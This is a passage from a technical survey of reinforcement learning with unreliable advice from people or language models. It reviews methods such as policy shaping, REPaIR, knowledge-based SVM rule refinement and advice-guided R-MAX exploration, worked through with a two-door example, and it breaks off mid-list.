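An agent that learns only from labels that are wrong half the time must fail, because such labels contain no information. This agent could master the maze from task reward alone, in about 25,000 steps, but adding the labels stopped it from doing so. Najar and colleagues found that labels given on every step outweighed the task reward, and they expected the reward to matter more if labels were rarer. Advise would have ignored these labels if $C$ had been set to its true value of 0.5.

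The robot learned better despite wrong labels when the teacher also made hand signals for the correct action, even though it had to work out what each signal meant. The same signal appears in many states, so the robot can pool the labels from all of them and average out random errors. With 30% of the labels wrong, it mastered sorting in 643 steps and the maze in 135. With 50% wrong, most sessions failed even when the robot also received task reward.

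Giving Wei and colleagues' simulated arm the exact value of $C$ helped little on average once some labels were wrong. With the best of ten settings for each method, the gain over the unaided agent was 15% when 75% of the labels were correct and 6%, which was not statistically significant, when 60% were. A shorter version, *Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces (Student Abstract)* (2021), leaves tests with a wrong value of $C$ to future work.

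A cruder defence is to ignore some of the advice at random. *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (Cruz, Magg and colleagues, 2019) used the term *learner obedience* for the share of advice that an agent follows. A simulated robot had to wipe a table while moving a cup out of the way. It received a reward of 1 for finishing and −1 for a fatal mistake, such as trying to pick up the cup while holding the sponge. A previously trained agent suggested the next action on a quarter of the steps.

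When the advice was always correct, following only 25% of it was enough for the robot to do much better than learning alone. When 75% of the advice was correct, the robot did no better than without a teacher. At a consistency of 0.8 it learned about as well as it did alone, but at 0.95 it learned about as well as with perfect advice. Much of this difference arises because a fatal mistake ends the attempt. Over 20 steps, an obedient robot would receive an average of one wrong instruction per attempt at 0.8, and one every four attempts at 0.95.

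Low obedience helped when much of the advice was wrong, because the robot could sometimes choose for itself. But ignoring advice at random discards the same proportion of correct and incorrect suggestions. Following a quarter of the advice from a teacher who advises constantly amounts to following all the advice from a teacher who advises a quarter as often. Low obedience therefore limits the damage from a bad teacher, but it doesn't help the robot identify a bad teacher, and it discards useful advice from a good one.

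### Teachers who are right only in some states

The teacher in the earlier example is always right in 80% of states and always wrong in the rest. If the agent visits all states equally often and knows the task well, Yamagata and colleagues' local estimates will be close to 1 in most states and close to 0 in the others. Their method then averages these estimates to 0.8 and uses that figure in every state. They suggested estimating consistency for groups of states as a future extension.

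This kind of uneven knowledge arises easily, as Cruz and colleagues found when they chose a teacher for their cleaning robot. One trained agent had specialised in the shorter of two ways to clean the table. It had collected the most reward, 333 in total, but had never visited some of the states on the longer route. Another agent had explored both routes about equally, and its total reward was −13. Learners advised by the second agent learned faster and collected more reward than those advised by the first, because it could give useful advice in whatever state they reached.

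Estimating reliability separately in every state creates a different problem. By the time task reward has shown that a label is wrong in a particular state, the agent may already know what to do there. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz (2020), in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, made this point and looked for an earlier signal. Their method, REPaIR, records the highest total reward of any episode in which the agent took a given action in a given state and received a given label. It compares that total, $R$, with the lowest and highest totals on record:

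$$t = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}.$$

Trust in a positive label is $t$, and trust in a negative one is $1-t$. REPaIR keeps labels whose trust is above an upper threshold, reverses those below a lower one, and discards the rest.

After one trip through each door, the Q-values of both doors are still 0, but the totals are 10 and 2. Praise for the right door has a trust of $(2-2)/(10-2) = 0$, so REPaIR reverses it. If the agent has only gone right, and sometimes stopped before collecting the prize, its totals are 2 and 0, and praise for the right door receives full trust.

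Kessler Faulkner and colleagues tested REPaIR on a simulated task in which the agent placed four objects in one bin and two in another. They gave correct labels in a randomly chosen share of the states and wrong labels in the rest, so the errors were systematic. They compared policy shaping plus REPaIR, with $C$ fixed at 0.8, against policy shaping alone at ten values of $C$. When 40% of the states had correct labels, the version with REPaIR did significantly better than all ten. At 80%, it did better than five and worse than two. Adding REPaIR can therefore hurt performance when the designer happens to choose a suitable $C$. With perfect labels, Control Sharing with REPaIR did worse than the original at five of the ten settings, and Action Biasing with REPaIR did worse than the original at six.

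REPaIR was also tested on a robot arm that had to find and grasp a cup. A camera system gave the feedback, but the arm completely blocked its view of the cup in a quarter of the positions. REPaIR earned a total reward of 1,788 over training, compared with 1,680 for policy shaping at $C = 0.8$ and 1,027 at $C = 0.2$. With five runs of each, the differences weren't statistically significant.

In *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Scherf, Turan and Koert (2022) extended this idea to people who tell a robot what to do next. Their method, LUNAA, computes three indicators of trust for each state and uses the lowest. The indicators are how often the person's last ten instructions in that state agreed, how much total reward followed the advice, and how sure the person seemed, judging by response time and facial movements.

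In a small simulated grid, the advice was wrong in only one cell. When the wrong advice varied, checking agreement and reward helped the agent learn faster than either learning alone or trusting itself more on a fixed schedule. When the wrong advice was always the same, the checks gave no advantage over the fixed schedule, and both were slower than learning alone. Adding a simulated sign of uncertainty solved this problem, but only if wrong advice usually came with that sign. If the teacher seemed certain half the time when it was wrong, the agent was again slower than when learning alone.

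The same study, in which 28 people advised a real robot, suggests that people who are sincerely mistaken may show no sign of doubt. Participants saw blue and orange objects and boxes with matching labels, but the robot had to sort by weight, which only it could measure. Before they received any feedback, participants often chose the wrong box, yet they took a median of 1.60 seconds to choose, slightly less than the 1.81 seconds they took over advice such as "grasp". In another experiment they knew that weight mattered, and took 2.56 seconds to choose a box for an unfamiliar object, compared with 1.17 for a familiar one. A slow response can therefore be a sign that a person is guessing, but the person who sincerely believes in the right-hand door would answer quickly.

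Scherf and colleagues still found that, in the colour experiment, the robot learned faster from the participants' recorded advice with agreement and reward together than with the fixed schedule. The robot kept practising after the advice stopped, so it had a chance to find higher rewards than the advice had led to.

### Language models as teachers

Some researchers have replaced the human adviser with a language model, which can answer at every step and can also report how confident it is. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2024), in *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to suggest actions in a small grid world. They ran it several times on the same situation with randomly chosen parts of the network switched off. If the averaged answer is spread over many actions, its entropy $H$ is high and the agent relies more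 on its own policy:

$$\pi = (1-H)\,\pi_{\text{model}} + H\,\pi_{\text{agent}}.$$

Shoaeinaeini and Harrison warn that a model can be confident and wrong. In the two-door task, a model that gives the right-hand door a probability of 0.95 has an entropy of 0.29, on a scale where 1 is complete uncertainty. Even an agent that knows both prizes would choose the right-hand door about 68% of the time. The formula does not lower the model's weight when its advice leads to a poor prize.

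*Uncertainty-Aware LLM-Guided Policy Shaping for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Bhatta, Dangol and colleagues, 2026) used the same blend in a task where the agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent succeeded in 99.9% of training episodes on a 4×4 grid and 99.7% on an 8×8 grid. Without the uncertainty estimate, it succeeded in 94.0% and 72.3%. These results come from a single random seed and don't test a bad teacher. The language model that guided the agent had learned from an optimal planner and chose the planner's action 99.17% of the time. It also helped choose actions throughout, so the success rates partly measure the language model's skill rather than the agent's.

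Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026), in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning*, used much less reliable advisers, two Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They point out that a model asked the same question repeatedly tends to repeat the same error, so its answers aren't independent evidence. Their controller predicts the possible answers before each call and calls the model only if a cautious estimate of the benefit exceeds the cost. A separate check determines whether the agent should carry out the suggested action.

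In a task where the agent had to walk to an object, asking the smaller model at every step lowered the average return from 0.093 to 0.056. With the controller, the return rose to 0.122, and the number of calls fell from about 3,400 to 75. The larger model gave almost the same results. On a second task, the agent did no better with either model than it did learning alone.

The gain came mostly from asking less often. When Shihab and colleagues made the same number of calls early in each episode, without choosing which states to ask about, the results were statistically indistinguishable from the controller's. The check on actions also gave no net benefit. When they corrupted half of the answers, it let through about 47% of the corrupted ones and blocked about a third of the correct ones, and switching it off slightly raised the return. In a simpler simulated task, where the adviser's reliability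 varied by state, a predictor that generalised across similar states settled 8.8 of 12 decisions, compared with 5.6 for one that treated each state separately. This supports Yamagata and colleagues' suggestion of grouping states, but Shihab and colleagues found no such benefit with the real language models.

Other designs don't estimate reliability. In *Memory-Based Advantage Shaping for LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model's influence fades once the agent's own policy is better than the guidance. *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations* (2025) gives the agent the model's hint as an extra input, and the agent learns from task reward when to follow it. In principle, such an agent could learn to go left whenever the hint in the hall is "go right", but it would first have to try the left door.

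People can also check the advice before the agent uses it. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (2026), researchers had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write its advice as short programs. They watched each program run and described any failure to the model so that it could write a better version. This catches programs that get stuck or never finish the task, but it can miss programs that finish with a smaller reward than they could have earned. For example, a program that always took the right-hand door would collect its prize of 2 every time, and a person who didn't know about the prize of 10 would have no reason to reject it.

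## Advice as rules that data can refine or discard

A verdict or an instruction usually concerns one situation, whereas a rule such as "if you are close to the goal and the goalkeeper is out of position, shoot" covers thousands. Teachers have to state a rule only once, which saves them a lot of work, but a mistaken rule causes errors in every state that meets its conditions, including states its author did not foresee.

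A rule that sounds harmless can still impair learning. In one experiment in *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers told an agent before training that "whenever you are on a ladder, go up". The environment was simple and free of threats, yet the agent learned significantly worse with this rule than without it. Imperfect rules could still do harm when the researchers combined them with reward shaping. Advice worked better in a block-stacking task, where the agent asked an expert about the states it was most uncertain about.

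In the 1990s and 2000s, Jude Shavlik, Richard Maclin and others, many of them at the University of Wisconsin, built a series of learners that accept a person's rules at first but can later change or drop them.

### Rules inside a neural network

In *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements*, Maclin and Shavlik (1994) described an early version of the system they later named RATLE. Its agent played a video game on a seven-by-seven grid, collecting rewards and avoiding enemies. A neural network estimated the Q-value of each action. A person could write advice in a simple programming language at any point in training. One piece of advice was to move east and then north if an enemy is near in the west and an obstacle is near in the north.

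The system turned each rule into extra hidden units in the network. A hidden unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and gives an output near 1 if the total is well above a threshold or near 0 if it is well below. For a rule with two conditions, a designer might give each condition a weight of 4 and the unit a threshold of 6. If both conditions hold, the total is 2 above the threshold and a standard unit outputs 0.88. If only one holds, the total is 2 below and the output is 0.12. Another weight connects the unit to the recommended action and raises that action's Q-value when the unit is active. The technique came from Towell and Shavlik's *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, which combined a person's theory of a subject with classified examples.

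Q-learning then adjusts the new weights along with the others. Suppose the rule "in the hall, go right" adds 9 to the right door's Q-value. As the agent takes that door and collects prizes of 2, its prediction errors shrink the weight until the door's value is 2. The mistaken rule acts like a wrong starting Q-value, just as a mistaken potential does.

A single weight applies to every state that meets the rule's conditions, so a correction in one state affects all of them. This helps when a rule is wrong in all ten halls of a building, because bad results in one hall weaken it in the other nine. But if the rule is wrong in only one hall, bad results there also weaken it where it is right, until the network learns to tell that hall from the others.

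Nandivada (2000) summarised the 1994 experiments in lecture slides, *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)*. The agents trained for 1,000 episodes, received one of four sets of advice, and trained for another 2,000. An agent without advice trained for 3,000.

| Advice | Average total reward | Enemies captured | Actions survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 0.15 | 32.7 |
| Simple moves | 1.92 | 0.28 | 39.6 |
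| Non-local moves | 2.01 | 0.26 | 39.1 |
| Eliminating enemies | 1.87 | 0.44 | 38.3 |
| What to do when surrounded | 1.72 | 0.30 | 46.2 |

Advice about eliminating enemies led to the most captures, and advice about being surrounded led to the longest survival, so the agents evidently used the content of the rules. Agents ended up with about the same reward whether they received advice at the start, after 1,000 episodes or after 2,000.

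All four sets of advice helped. Maclin and Shavlik relied on further Q-learning to "wash out" the mistake when advice was poor, as Nandivada puts it. The abstract of their longer paper, *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (1996), lists experiments on good advice, its timing, follow-up advice and a simpler method of using advice, but none on wrong advice. None of these results shows how long a bad rule persists in the network or how much it reduces reward. Gustafson (2000), a student who reviewed the 1994 paper in *Paper Review #5*, also suspected that the extra units might need more training, which would offset some of the time that advice saves.

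Training also doesn't show the person what changed in their rules. *A Framework for Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning* (Shavlik, 1992) divides this kind of learning into three stages: inserting the rules, refining them by training, and extracting the refined rules from the network. Without the third stage, the person's rule remains only as altered weights, and a mistake in it can disappear without anyone finding out it was there.

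### Rules as soft constraints

*Giving Advice about Preferred Actions to Reinforcement Learners Via Knowledge-Based Kernel Regression* (Maclin, Shavlik and colleagues, 2005) presented a later method that kept each rule separate from the rest of the model. The learner estimates each action's Q-value as a weighted sum of the state's features plus a constant, $Q_a(x) = w_a^\top x + b_a$. It finds the weights by solving an optimisation problem that includes the agent's experience and the person's rules.

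In the original method, *knowledge-based kernel regression* (KBKR), a person had to advise in terms of Q-values, for example that shooting is worth at least 1 when the player is within 15 metres of the goal and has a clear enough angle. Few people know what a Q-value of 1 means in a soccer game. A person could be right about when to shoot and still give bad advice by choosing the wrong number. The 2005 version, Pref-KBKR, accepts a preference between two actions instead:

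$$Bx \le d \;\Rightarrow\; Q_p(x) - Q_n(x) \ge \beta$$

The matrix $B$ and the vector $d$ encode the rule's conditions, such as those on distance and angle. Wherever these conditions hold, the preferred action $p$ should be worth at least $\beta$ more than the other action, $n$.

The learner then minimises

$$\sum_a \big(\lVert w_a\rVert_1 + \nu\,|b_a| + C\,\lVert s_a\rVert_1\big) + \sum_i \big(\mu_1 \lVert z_i\rVert_1 + \mu_2\,\zeta_i\big),$$

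subject to these constraints for every action $a$ and every rule $i$:

$$\begin{aligned} -s_a &\le A_a w_a + b_a - y_a \le s_a,\\ -z_i &\le w_p - w_n + B_i^\top u_i \le z_i,\\ \zeta_i - d_i^\top u_i &\ge \beta_i - b_p + b_n, \qquad u_i,\ \zeta_i \ge 0. \end{aligned}$$

Each row of $A_a$ is a state in which the agent took action $a$, and $y_a$ holds the values it should learn for those states. The errors on these examples are $s_a$, and $C$ is the penalty weight on them. The first two terms of the objective favour simple models. The last two contain the *slack variables* $z_i$ and $\zeta_i$, which measure how far the solution falls short of a rule. The learner can break any rule, but each unit of slack adds a penalty of $\mu_1$ or $\mu_2$. If a rule were a hard constraint, it would have no slack variables, and the learner would have to satisfy it however much data contradicted it.

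The helper variables $u_i$, one for each condition, let the solver handle a rule that covers infinitely many states. If both slack variables are zero, then $w_p - w_n = -B^\top u$, and for any state that meets the conditions

$$Q_p(x) - Q_n(x) = -u^\top Bx + b_p - b_n \;\ge\; -u^\top d + b_p - b_n \;\ge\; \beta.$$

The first inequality holds because $Bx \le d$ and $u$ is never negative, and the second is the last of the three constraints.

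This construction has a side effect on features that are missing from a rule. For those features, $B^\top u$ is zero, so the learner must give both actions the same weight or incur a slack penalty, because a missing feature could take any value, and if the weights differed, an extreme value would break the rule. A sensible rule about distance can therefore distort what the agent learns about all the other features. Designers can prevent this by adding each feature's legal range to the rule's conditions.

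### When the data win

In the two-door task, the mistaken person's rule might be "in the hall, prefer right to left by 1". The true values are 2 and 10, a difference of −8, so the rule is off by 9. To keep it, the learner has to lower its estimate for the left door from 10 to 1, raise its estimate for the right door from 2 to 11, or do some of each. Every trip through a door whose estimate is off by 9 adds $9C$ to the total, so the cheapest choice is to misjudge the door with fewer trips. If that door has $n_{\min}$ trips, keeping the rule costs $9\,C\,n_{\min}$. Breaking it costs $9\mu_2$. Leaving aside the terms that favour simple models, the learner breaks the rule when

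$$C\,n_{\min} > \mu_2.$$

The 9 cancels out, so a badly wrong rule takes as many trips to overturn as a slightly wrong one. With $C = 1$ and $\mu_2 = 100$, the rule stands until the agent has gone through each door more than 100 times. Until then the agent prefers the right-hand door, so with ε-greedy exploration at ε = 0.1 it needs about 2,000 visits to go left 100 times. If it never goes left, keeping the rule incurs no penalty.

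Repetition matters less here than in Advise, because a rule counts once, however many states it covers. The designer must still avoid entering the same rule twice, because each copy would have its own slack variables and the penalty for breaking the rule would double.

Once the agent has tried both doors, it can either keep the rule by misjudging the left door, with an error of 9 on every trip to the left, or break the rule, with a slack of 9. A designer can tell from these numbers that the rule and the data disagree, but not which part of the rule is wrong.

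### BreakAway and the falling price of disobedience

Maclin and colleagues tested Pref-KBKR in BreakAway, a simulated soccer task in which two attackers have ten seconds to score against a goalkeeper. The attacker with the ball can shoot, pass or move in one of four directions. The reward is 2 for a goal, 0 for a missed shot, and -1 for losing the ball or running out of time. Attackers that choose actions at random score in fewer than 3% of games.

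After 25,000 games, averaged over ten runs, Pref-KBKR earned significantly more reward per game than both KBKR and a learner without advice. But the KBKR agent received one rule for each action, while the Pref-KBKR agent was told when to prefer shooting, and when to prefer passing, over all five other actions. Some of its advantage may come from what those rules covered. All the advice was sensible, so the experiment shows that soft constraints can use good rules but doesn't show how well they work with bad ones.

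Maclin and colleagues set $C$ to 100 divided by the number of examples, so the learner is penalized for its average error, and collecting more examples doesn't give the data more total weight. If this number covers both doors in the two-door task, $C\,n_{\min}$ is 100 times the less-used door's share of the examples, so it is at most 50. The penalty for breaking a rule, $\mu_2$, started at 100, and at that value the data could never overturn the mistaken person's rule.

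The data eventually override the rule because the penalty for breaking it falls on a fixed schedule. Maclin and colleagues multiplied both slack penalties by $e^{-g/2500}$, where $g$ is the number of games played. The penalty of 100 drops to about 37 after 2,500 games, 1.8 after 10,000 and 0.005 after 25,000. An agent that had used both doors equally would break the rule after about 1,730 games. But BreakAway's agents explored on only 2.5% of their choices, which in the two-door task would mean going left on about one visit in eighty. The learner also kept at most 2,000 examples per action. With both settings, the rule would last roughly 7,700 games.

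This schedule treats correct and incorrect rules alike. Lowering the penalty for violating a correct rule does little harm if the agent has by then learned the same thing from experience. But as in PIES, the designer has to choose how fast the penalty falls without knowing how good the advice is. Maclin and colleagues used a single setting for the slack penalties and left others to future work.

*Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that also let advice fade, but stored it for each state instead of putting it into its values. The agent followed the stored advice with a probability that fell over time. It still learned better than unaided Q-learning when it received incorrect advice in more than half of its interactions. But it kept only the first piece of advice for each state and action, so a person who noticed a mistake could not correct it.

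Imperfect rules can also come from an agent's own experience. In *Transfer Learning via Advice Taking*, Torrey, Shavlik and colleagues had an agent learn rules from one task and use them as advice in another. These rules can be wrong simply because the second task is different, which is one reason to let the agent override them using data from that task.

### Correcting a threshold

Discarding a rule can lose whatever was right about it. Suppose the building has many halls, each with a lamp whose brightness ranges from 0 to 10. The right door has the better prize where the brightness is at least 7, but the person says "go right where the brightness is at least 3". If the learner discards this rule, it loses good advice about the brightest halls. It can instead refine the rule by raising the threshold from 3 to 7 and keeping the rest.

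The slack variables in KBKR can't make that correction. They weaken a rule's conclusion, but leave its conditions as they were. To change the conditions as well, Maclin, Wild and colleagues (2007) developed *rule-refining support vector machines* (RRSVM) in *Refining Rules Incorporated into Knowledge-Based Support Vector Learners Via Successive Linear Programming*. A support vector machine sorts examples into two classes according to whether $w^\top x + b$ is positive or negative, and it learns from examples that come with their correct class. RRSVM adds a correction $\delta$ to each rule:

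$$Bx \le d - \delta \;\Rightarrow\; w^\top x + b \ge 1.$$

It also adds $\rho\,\lVert\delta\rVert_1$ to the objective to penalize every change to the conditions. When a rule conflicts with the examples, the learner can now misclassify some examples, weaken the rule's conclusion or change its conditions, using whichever combination minimizes the objective.

The correction makes the problem harder because one constraint now multiplies $\delta$ by the helper variables $u$. Maclin and colleagues therefore alternate between two easier problems. They hold $\delta$ fixed and solve for $u$ and the model, then hold $u$ fixed and solve for $\delta$ and the model. No step can increase the objective, so its value converges, although the result may not be the best solution overall.

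They first tested the method on artificial data. Each example had ten features with random values between 0 and 1, and its class was positive if

$$3f_1 - 4f_2 + 0.5 > 0.$$

The other eight features were irrelevant. The good rule gave this condition correctly, while the bad rule replaced the 0 with −1. Half of all possible examples are positive, but the bad rule labels about 74% positive, so nearly a third of its positive labels are wrong. The researchers trained each learner on 10 to 200 examples and tested it on 1,000 others, repeating the experiment 20 times.

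| Learner | With the good rule | With the bad rule |
|---|---|---|
| Has to use the rule | Better than no advice | Worse than no advice |
| Can ignore the rule | Better than no advice | About the same as no advice |
| Can refine the rule | Better than no advice | Soon as good as with the good rule |

With 100 or more examples, the learner that had to use the bad rule did significantly worse than the one without advice. It also had slack variables, but the penalty on them was always at least 1,000 per unit. The learner that could ignore the rule could also set this penalty to zero. It chose its settings by *cross-validation*, repeatedly training on most of the examples and checking the result on the rest. A rule in a soft constraint is therefore easier to discard when the penalty is lower, and here the learner needed examples with known answers to find a suitable penalty.

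*Human-Guided Learning of Column Networks* (2019) shows the same dependence in a neural network that classifies linked items. The researchers gave the advice a weight of $\alpha$ and the data a weight of $1-\alpha$. When they deliberately reversed some of the labels that the rules recommended, the network performed well if $\alpha$ was 0.5 or less. They had used $\alpha = 1$ in their experiments with good advice. Keeping that setting with a bad teacher would give the data no weight in the cases the rules cover.

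The researchers had moved the rule's threshold by 1, and RRSVM's average correction, $\delta$, quickly approached 1 as the number of examples grew. The person who wrote the rule could see from this value that the conclusion was sound but the threshold was off by 1. If the rule were discarded instead, they would learn only that it didn't help.

### A correction that misses the mistake

The second test used 106 real DNA sequences, half of which contained a *promoter*, a stretch of DNA where the cell starts reading a gene. Maclin and colleagues built one rule from older biological rules. It counts matching letters in two regions and calls a sequence a promoter if there are at least 5 matches in the first and at least 4 in the second. For the poor version, they lowered both thresholds to 2. If every letter were random and equally likely, the poor version would accept nearly half of all sequences,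 while the original would accept fewer than one in 200.

As before, the learner that had to use the poor rule did very badly, and the one that could ignore it did about as well as a learner without advice. RRSVM with the poor rule had the lowest average error of all the learners compared, though its lead over the learners with the original rule wasn't statistically significant. Neural networks built with Towell and Shavlik's method had done even better on these sequences, but finding out how such a network has changed a rule takes a separate, more complicated procedure.

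The corrections were less consistent than in the artificial test. RRSVM raised both thresholds in about 60% of cases. In the rest, it raised only one to a strict value (5 or 6 for the first, 6 or 7 for the second) and left the other at 2. A biologist who saw one of those results would conclude that only one threshold had been too low, when the researchers had lowered both. The refined rule classified the sequences well, but it didn't always identify the mistake. Several corrections can fit the same examples, especially when there are only about a hundred.

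### Rotating a rule's boundary

RRSVM can shift the boundary of the region where a rule applies, but it can't change the boundary's angle. Kunapuli, Maclin and Shavlik (2011) removed that limit in *Advice Refinement in Knowledge-Based SVMs*. Their method, arkSVM, corrects both sides of the condition:

$$(B - F)\,x \le d - \delta.$$

The matrix $F$ changes how much each feature counts in each condition, which rotates the boundary.

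An example from the same paper shows why this helps. Examples are positive when $x_1 + x_2$ is above 2, but the person's rule calls everything positive if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both at least 0. The rule is wrong about the point (0.5, 0.5), whose sum is 1. RRSVM can move the limits, for example to 1 and 1, but then the rule no longer covers (3, 0.5), which is positive. Rotating the boundary onto the line $x_1 + x_2 = 2$ lets arkSVM exclude (0.5, 0.5) and keep (3, 0.5). It can also extend a rule into areas the person never mentioned, if the examples there agree with it.

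Kunapuli and colleagues tried the method on medical records of 768 Pima women, with the task of predicting who would develop diabetes within five years. They wrote six rules based on published guidelines and studies, including these:

- If plasma glucose is at most 126, the person will not develop diabetes.
- If plasma glucose is at least 140, the person will develop diabetes.
- If the score for family history is at least 0.5 and the person is at least 31, the person will develop diabetes.

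The first and third rules contradict each other for a 40-year-old with a family-history score of 0.8 and a glucose level of 110. Each rule describes a real tendency, but neither was accurate enough to apply without exceptions. At least one had to be refined or discarded, and the examples could help show which.

The researchers trained the learners on up to 100 records and tested them on 412 others, averaging over ten runs. Unrefined rules helped at first, especially with as few as 30 records, but their benefit faded as the training set grew. The methods that refined the rules predicted better from few records and also reached a better final result.

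The more freely a learner can change a rule, the harder the result is to read. In RRSVM, a condition such as "at least 31 years old" is still about age after refinement, and only the number changes. In arkSVM, it can become a condition on a weighted sum of all eight measurements in the records. To make the refined family-history rule readable, Kunapuli and colleagues sampled points around its new region and fitted a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to them. They call this a naive approach. A doctor would be reading an approximation of the corrected rule, and it would be hard to tell any error the tree added from a finding about diabetes.

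In the last test, real people supplied the rules. They first learned to predict whether a tower in the strategy game Wargus would survive an attack, and then gave advice about particular examples through a graphical interface. Their rules included that the tower falls if there are at least five archers, or at least one ballista (a kind of large crossbow). On 1,000 test examples, arkSVM did significantly better than both RRSVM and the method that used the rules unrefined. This is stronger evidence about ordinary human mistakes than the earlier tests with deliberately altered thresholds, because these people gave their honest view of the game. But they had just practised the task, so their rules may have been better than those of someone relying on old experience.

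### Repairing an agent's rules

All the tests of RRSVM and arkSVM described here use classification tasks. Even in Wargus, the learner only predicted whether a tower would fall and never played the game. Maclin and colleagues planned to apply RRSVM to soccer advice in future work.

A wrong rule is harder to correct in an agent because the agent's behaviour determines which data it collects. In the artificial test, the researchers drew examples at random from the whole range of values, so many fell between the correct threshold and the wrong one and exposed the error. In the building with the lamps, the equivalent evidence comes from going left in halls with a brightness between 3 and 7, but the mistaken rule sends the agent right in those halls. The agent also has no labels showing which door is correct, only Q-values that it is still learning, and these may be wrong for many trips after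 it first finds the better prize.

Refinement also requires a rule whose conditions can be usefully adjusted. "Go right where the brightness is at least 3" has a threshold that the learner can move. "In the hall, go right" has no threshold, and its mistake is in the conclusion. The only change to its conditions that would help is to exclude the hall, but the rule would then apply nowhere. RRSVM stops and reports failure if no possible state meets a rule's conditions. The learner can discard the rule by accepting a slack penalty, but it can't refine it.

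Perhaps the mistaken person's rule was correct until someone swapped the prizes last week. Suppose the person had said "go right on any day this month", and the agent's state included the date. With enough examples from before and after the swap, a learner like RRSVM could move the rule's end date back to the day of the swap. The person could then use that date to work out what had gone wrong.

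## Advice that only steers exploration

In some designs, advice determines only what the agent tries first, and the task reward determines which actions it ends up choosing. The agent doesn't need to correct a mistaken rule in these designs, because the rule never affects its estimates of each action's value. Wrong advice slows learning, but the agent can still find the best policy if it eventually tries what the person advised against.

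### Ranking untried moves

In *Advice-Based Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues added advice to R-MAX, a model-based learner. R-MAX records where each move led and what reward it brought, and works out its policy from that record. It assumes any move it hasn't tried earns the highest possible reward, so it keeps heading for the nearest untried move. The advice changes which untried move it heads for next.

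In their main example, the agent crosses a grid to fetch a key and open a door. The door is worth 1,000, each step costs 1 and stepping on a nail costs 10. The person gives advice before training in *linear temporal logic*, a formal language with operators such as $\Box$ ("always"), $\Diamond$ ("eventually") and $\bigcirc$ ("at the next step"). "Always avoid potholes" and "get the key and then go to the door" become

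$$\Box\,\forall (p \in \text{potholes}).\,\neg\,\text{at}(p) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Diamond\big(\text{at(key)} \wedge \bigcirc\Diamond\,\text{at(door)}\big).$$

A program turns each formula into a small state machine that tracks how much of the advice the agent has followed. The next goal is the key until the agent has it, and then the door. The agent scores each move by estimating how many steps would remain after it to reach the next goal, counting squares and ignoring walls. If the key is three squares to the right, moving right scores 2 and any other move scores 4. Moves that would break a prohibition, such as stepping into a pothole, go on a warning list.

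The agent then heads for the lowest-scoring untried move that isn't on the warning list, choosing the nearest if several tie. If every untried move it can reach is on the list, it tries those too.

Because of this last rule, misleading advice can't prevent the agent from finding the best policy. If moves always have the same result, the agent needs to try each one only once to learn what it does. Whatever the advice, the agent keeps seeking untried moves as long as it can reach any, so it eventually has an exact record of everything within reach and can calculate the best policy. The advice affects only the order in which the agent tries the moves.

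In the two-door task, the person's advice might be "always avoid the left door". The agent goes right on its first trip and finds the prize of 2. It has now tried everything on that side, so on its second trip it goes left despite the warning and finds the 10. From the third trip on, it always goes left. An R-MAX learner without advice would also need one trip through each door, so the wrong advice doesn't lengthen training here.

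The guarantee is weaker when moves have random results, because the agent must try each move several times and still has only an estimate of its results. An earlier version, *Using Advice in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, stated that the method would reach a near-optimal policy in such environments no matter how good or bad the advice was. In the later paper, Toro Icarte and colleagues proved the guarantee only for environments without randomness. They expected the result for random environments to hold but called for further investigation.

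### Stepping on every nail

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 25 by 50 squares, with 20 runs for each piece of advice. To mislead one agent, they advised it to go to every nail. It performed worse at first than the agents with better advice, but it still converged to an optimal policy within the 20,000 training steps plotted. For comparison, the agent had up to 10,000 moves to try, because it could make four moves from each of at most 1,250 squares, and each move counted separately with and without the key.

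Sensible advice also had a drawback. The agent told to get the key and go to the door quickly found a way to do so, but its route crossed nails, and it took longer to find the best route than the agent without advice. Without advice, R-MAX explores whatever is nearby, which completes the record efficiently, while an agent following advice passes untried squares on its way to promising ones.

A second experiment used ten random maps, each with four rooms full of nails, walls and holes. Falling into a hole carried a penalty of 1,000 and ended the attempt. Without advice, the agent never reached the last door in 50,000 training steps. Advice to collect keys and go to doors didn't help, because the agent always fell into a hole first. The agent did best with both that advice and a warning about holes and nails.

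The guarantee of eventual optimality has little practical value on maps of this size. Each room also had three cookies that disappeared when eaten, so the agent had to treat the same square as a different situation depending on which cookies were left. Twelve cookies allow 4,096 combinations, which gives several million moves to try in the last room alone. No agent can try them all in 50,000 steps, so its final policy will depend on where the advice sent it. In a large task, wrong advice can therefore still keep the agent from finding the best policy.

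### A plan with a missing flag

The same gap between eventual and practical success affects potential-based shaping, whose extra reward cancels out in the long run. In *Overcoming incorrect knowledge in plan-based reward shaping*, Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko studied agents that receive this reward for following a person's plan. An agent walks through a maze of rooms, collects flags and takes them to an exit, where it earns 100 for each flag. The plan lists steps in order, and a state's potential is the position of its matching step in the plan, multiplied by a constant. If a state matches no step, the agent keeps the potential of the last state that did.

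Suppose the plan is to collect a flag in room C and then another in room A, but room C is empty. Every step after entering room C requires the agent to be carrying the missing flag, so the agent can never match those steps. The highest potential it can reach is in the empty room. The reward for going there cancels out when the agent leaves, but the plan gives it no guidance about the flag that does exist.

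In the experiments, agents with one, two or three nonexistent flags in their plans performed suboptimally throughout. Each run lasted 50,000 episodes, and nothing significant changed after the first 5,000. Efthymiadis and colleagues therefore let the agent correct the plan, in four steps:

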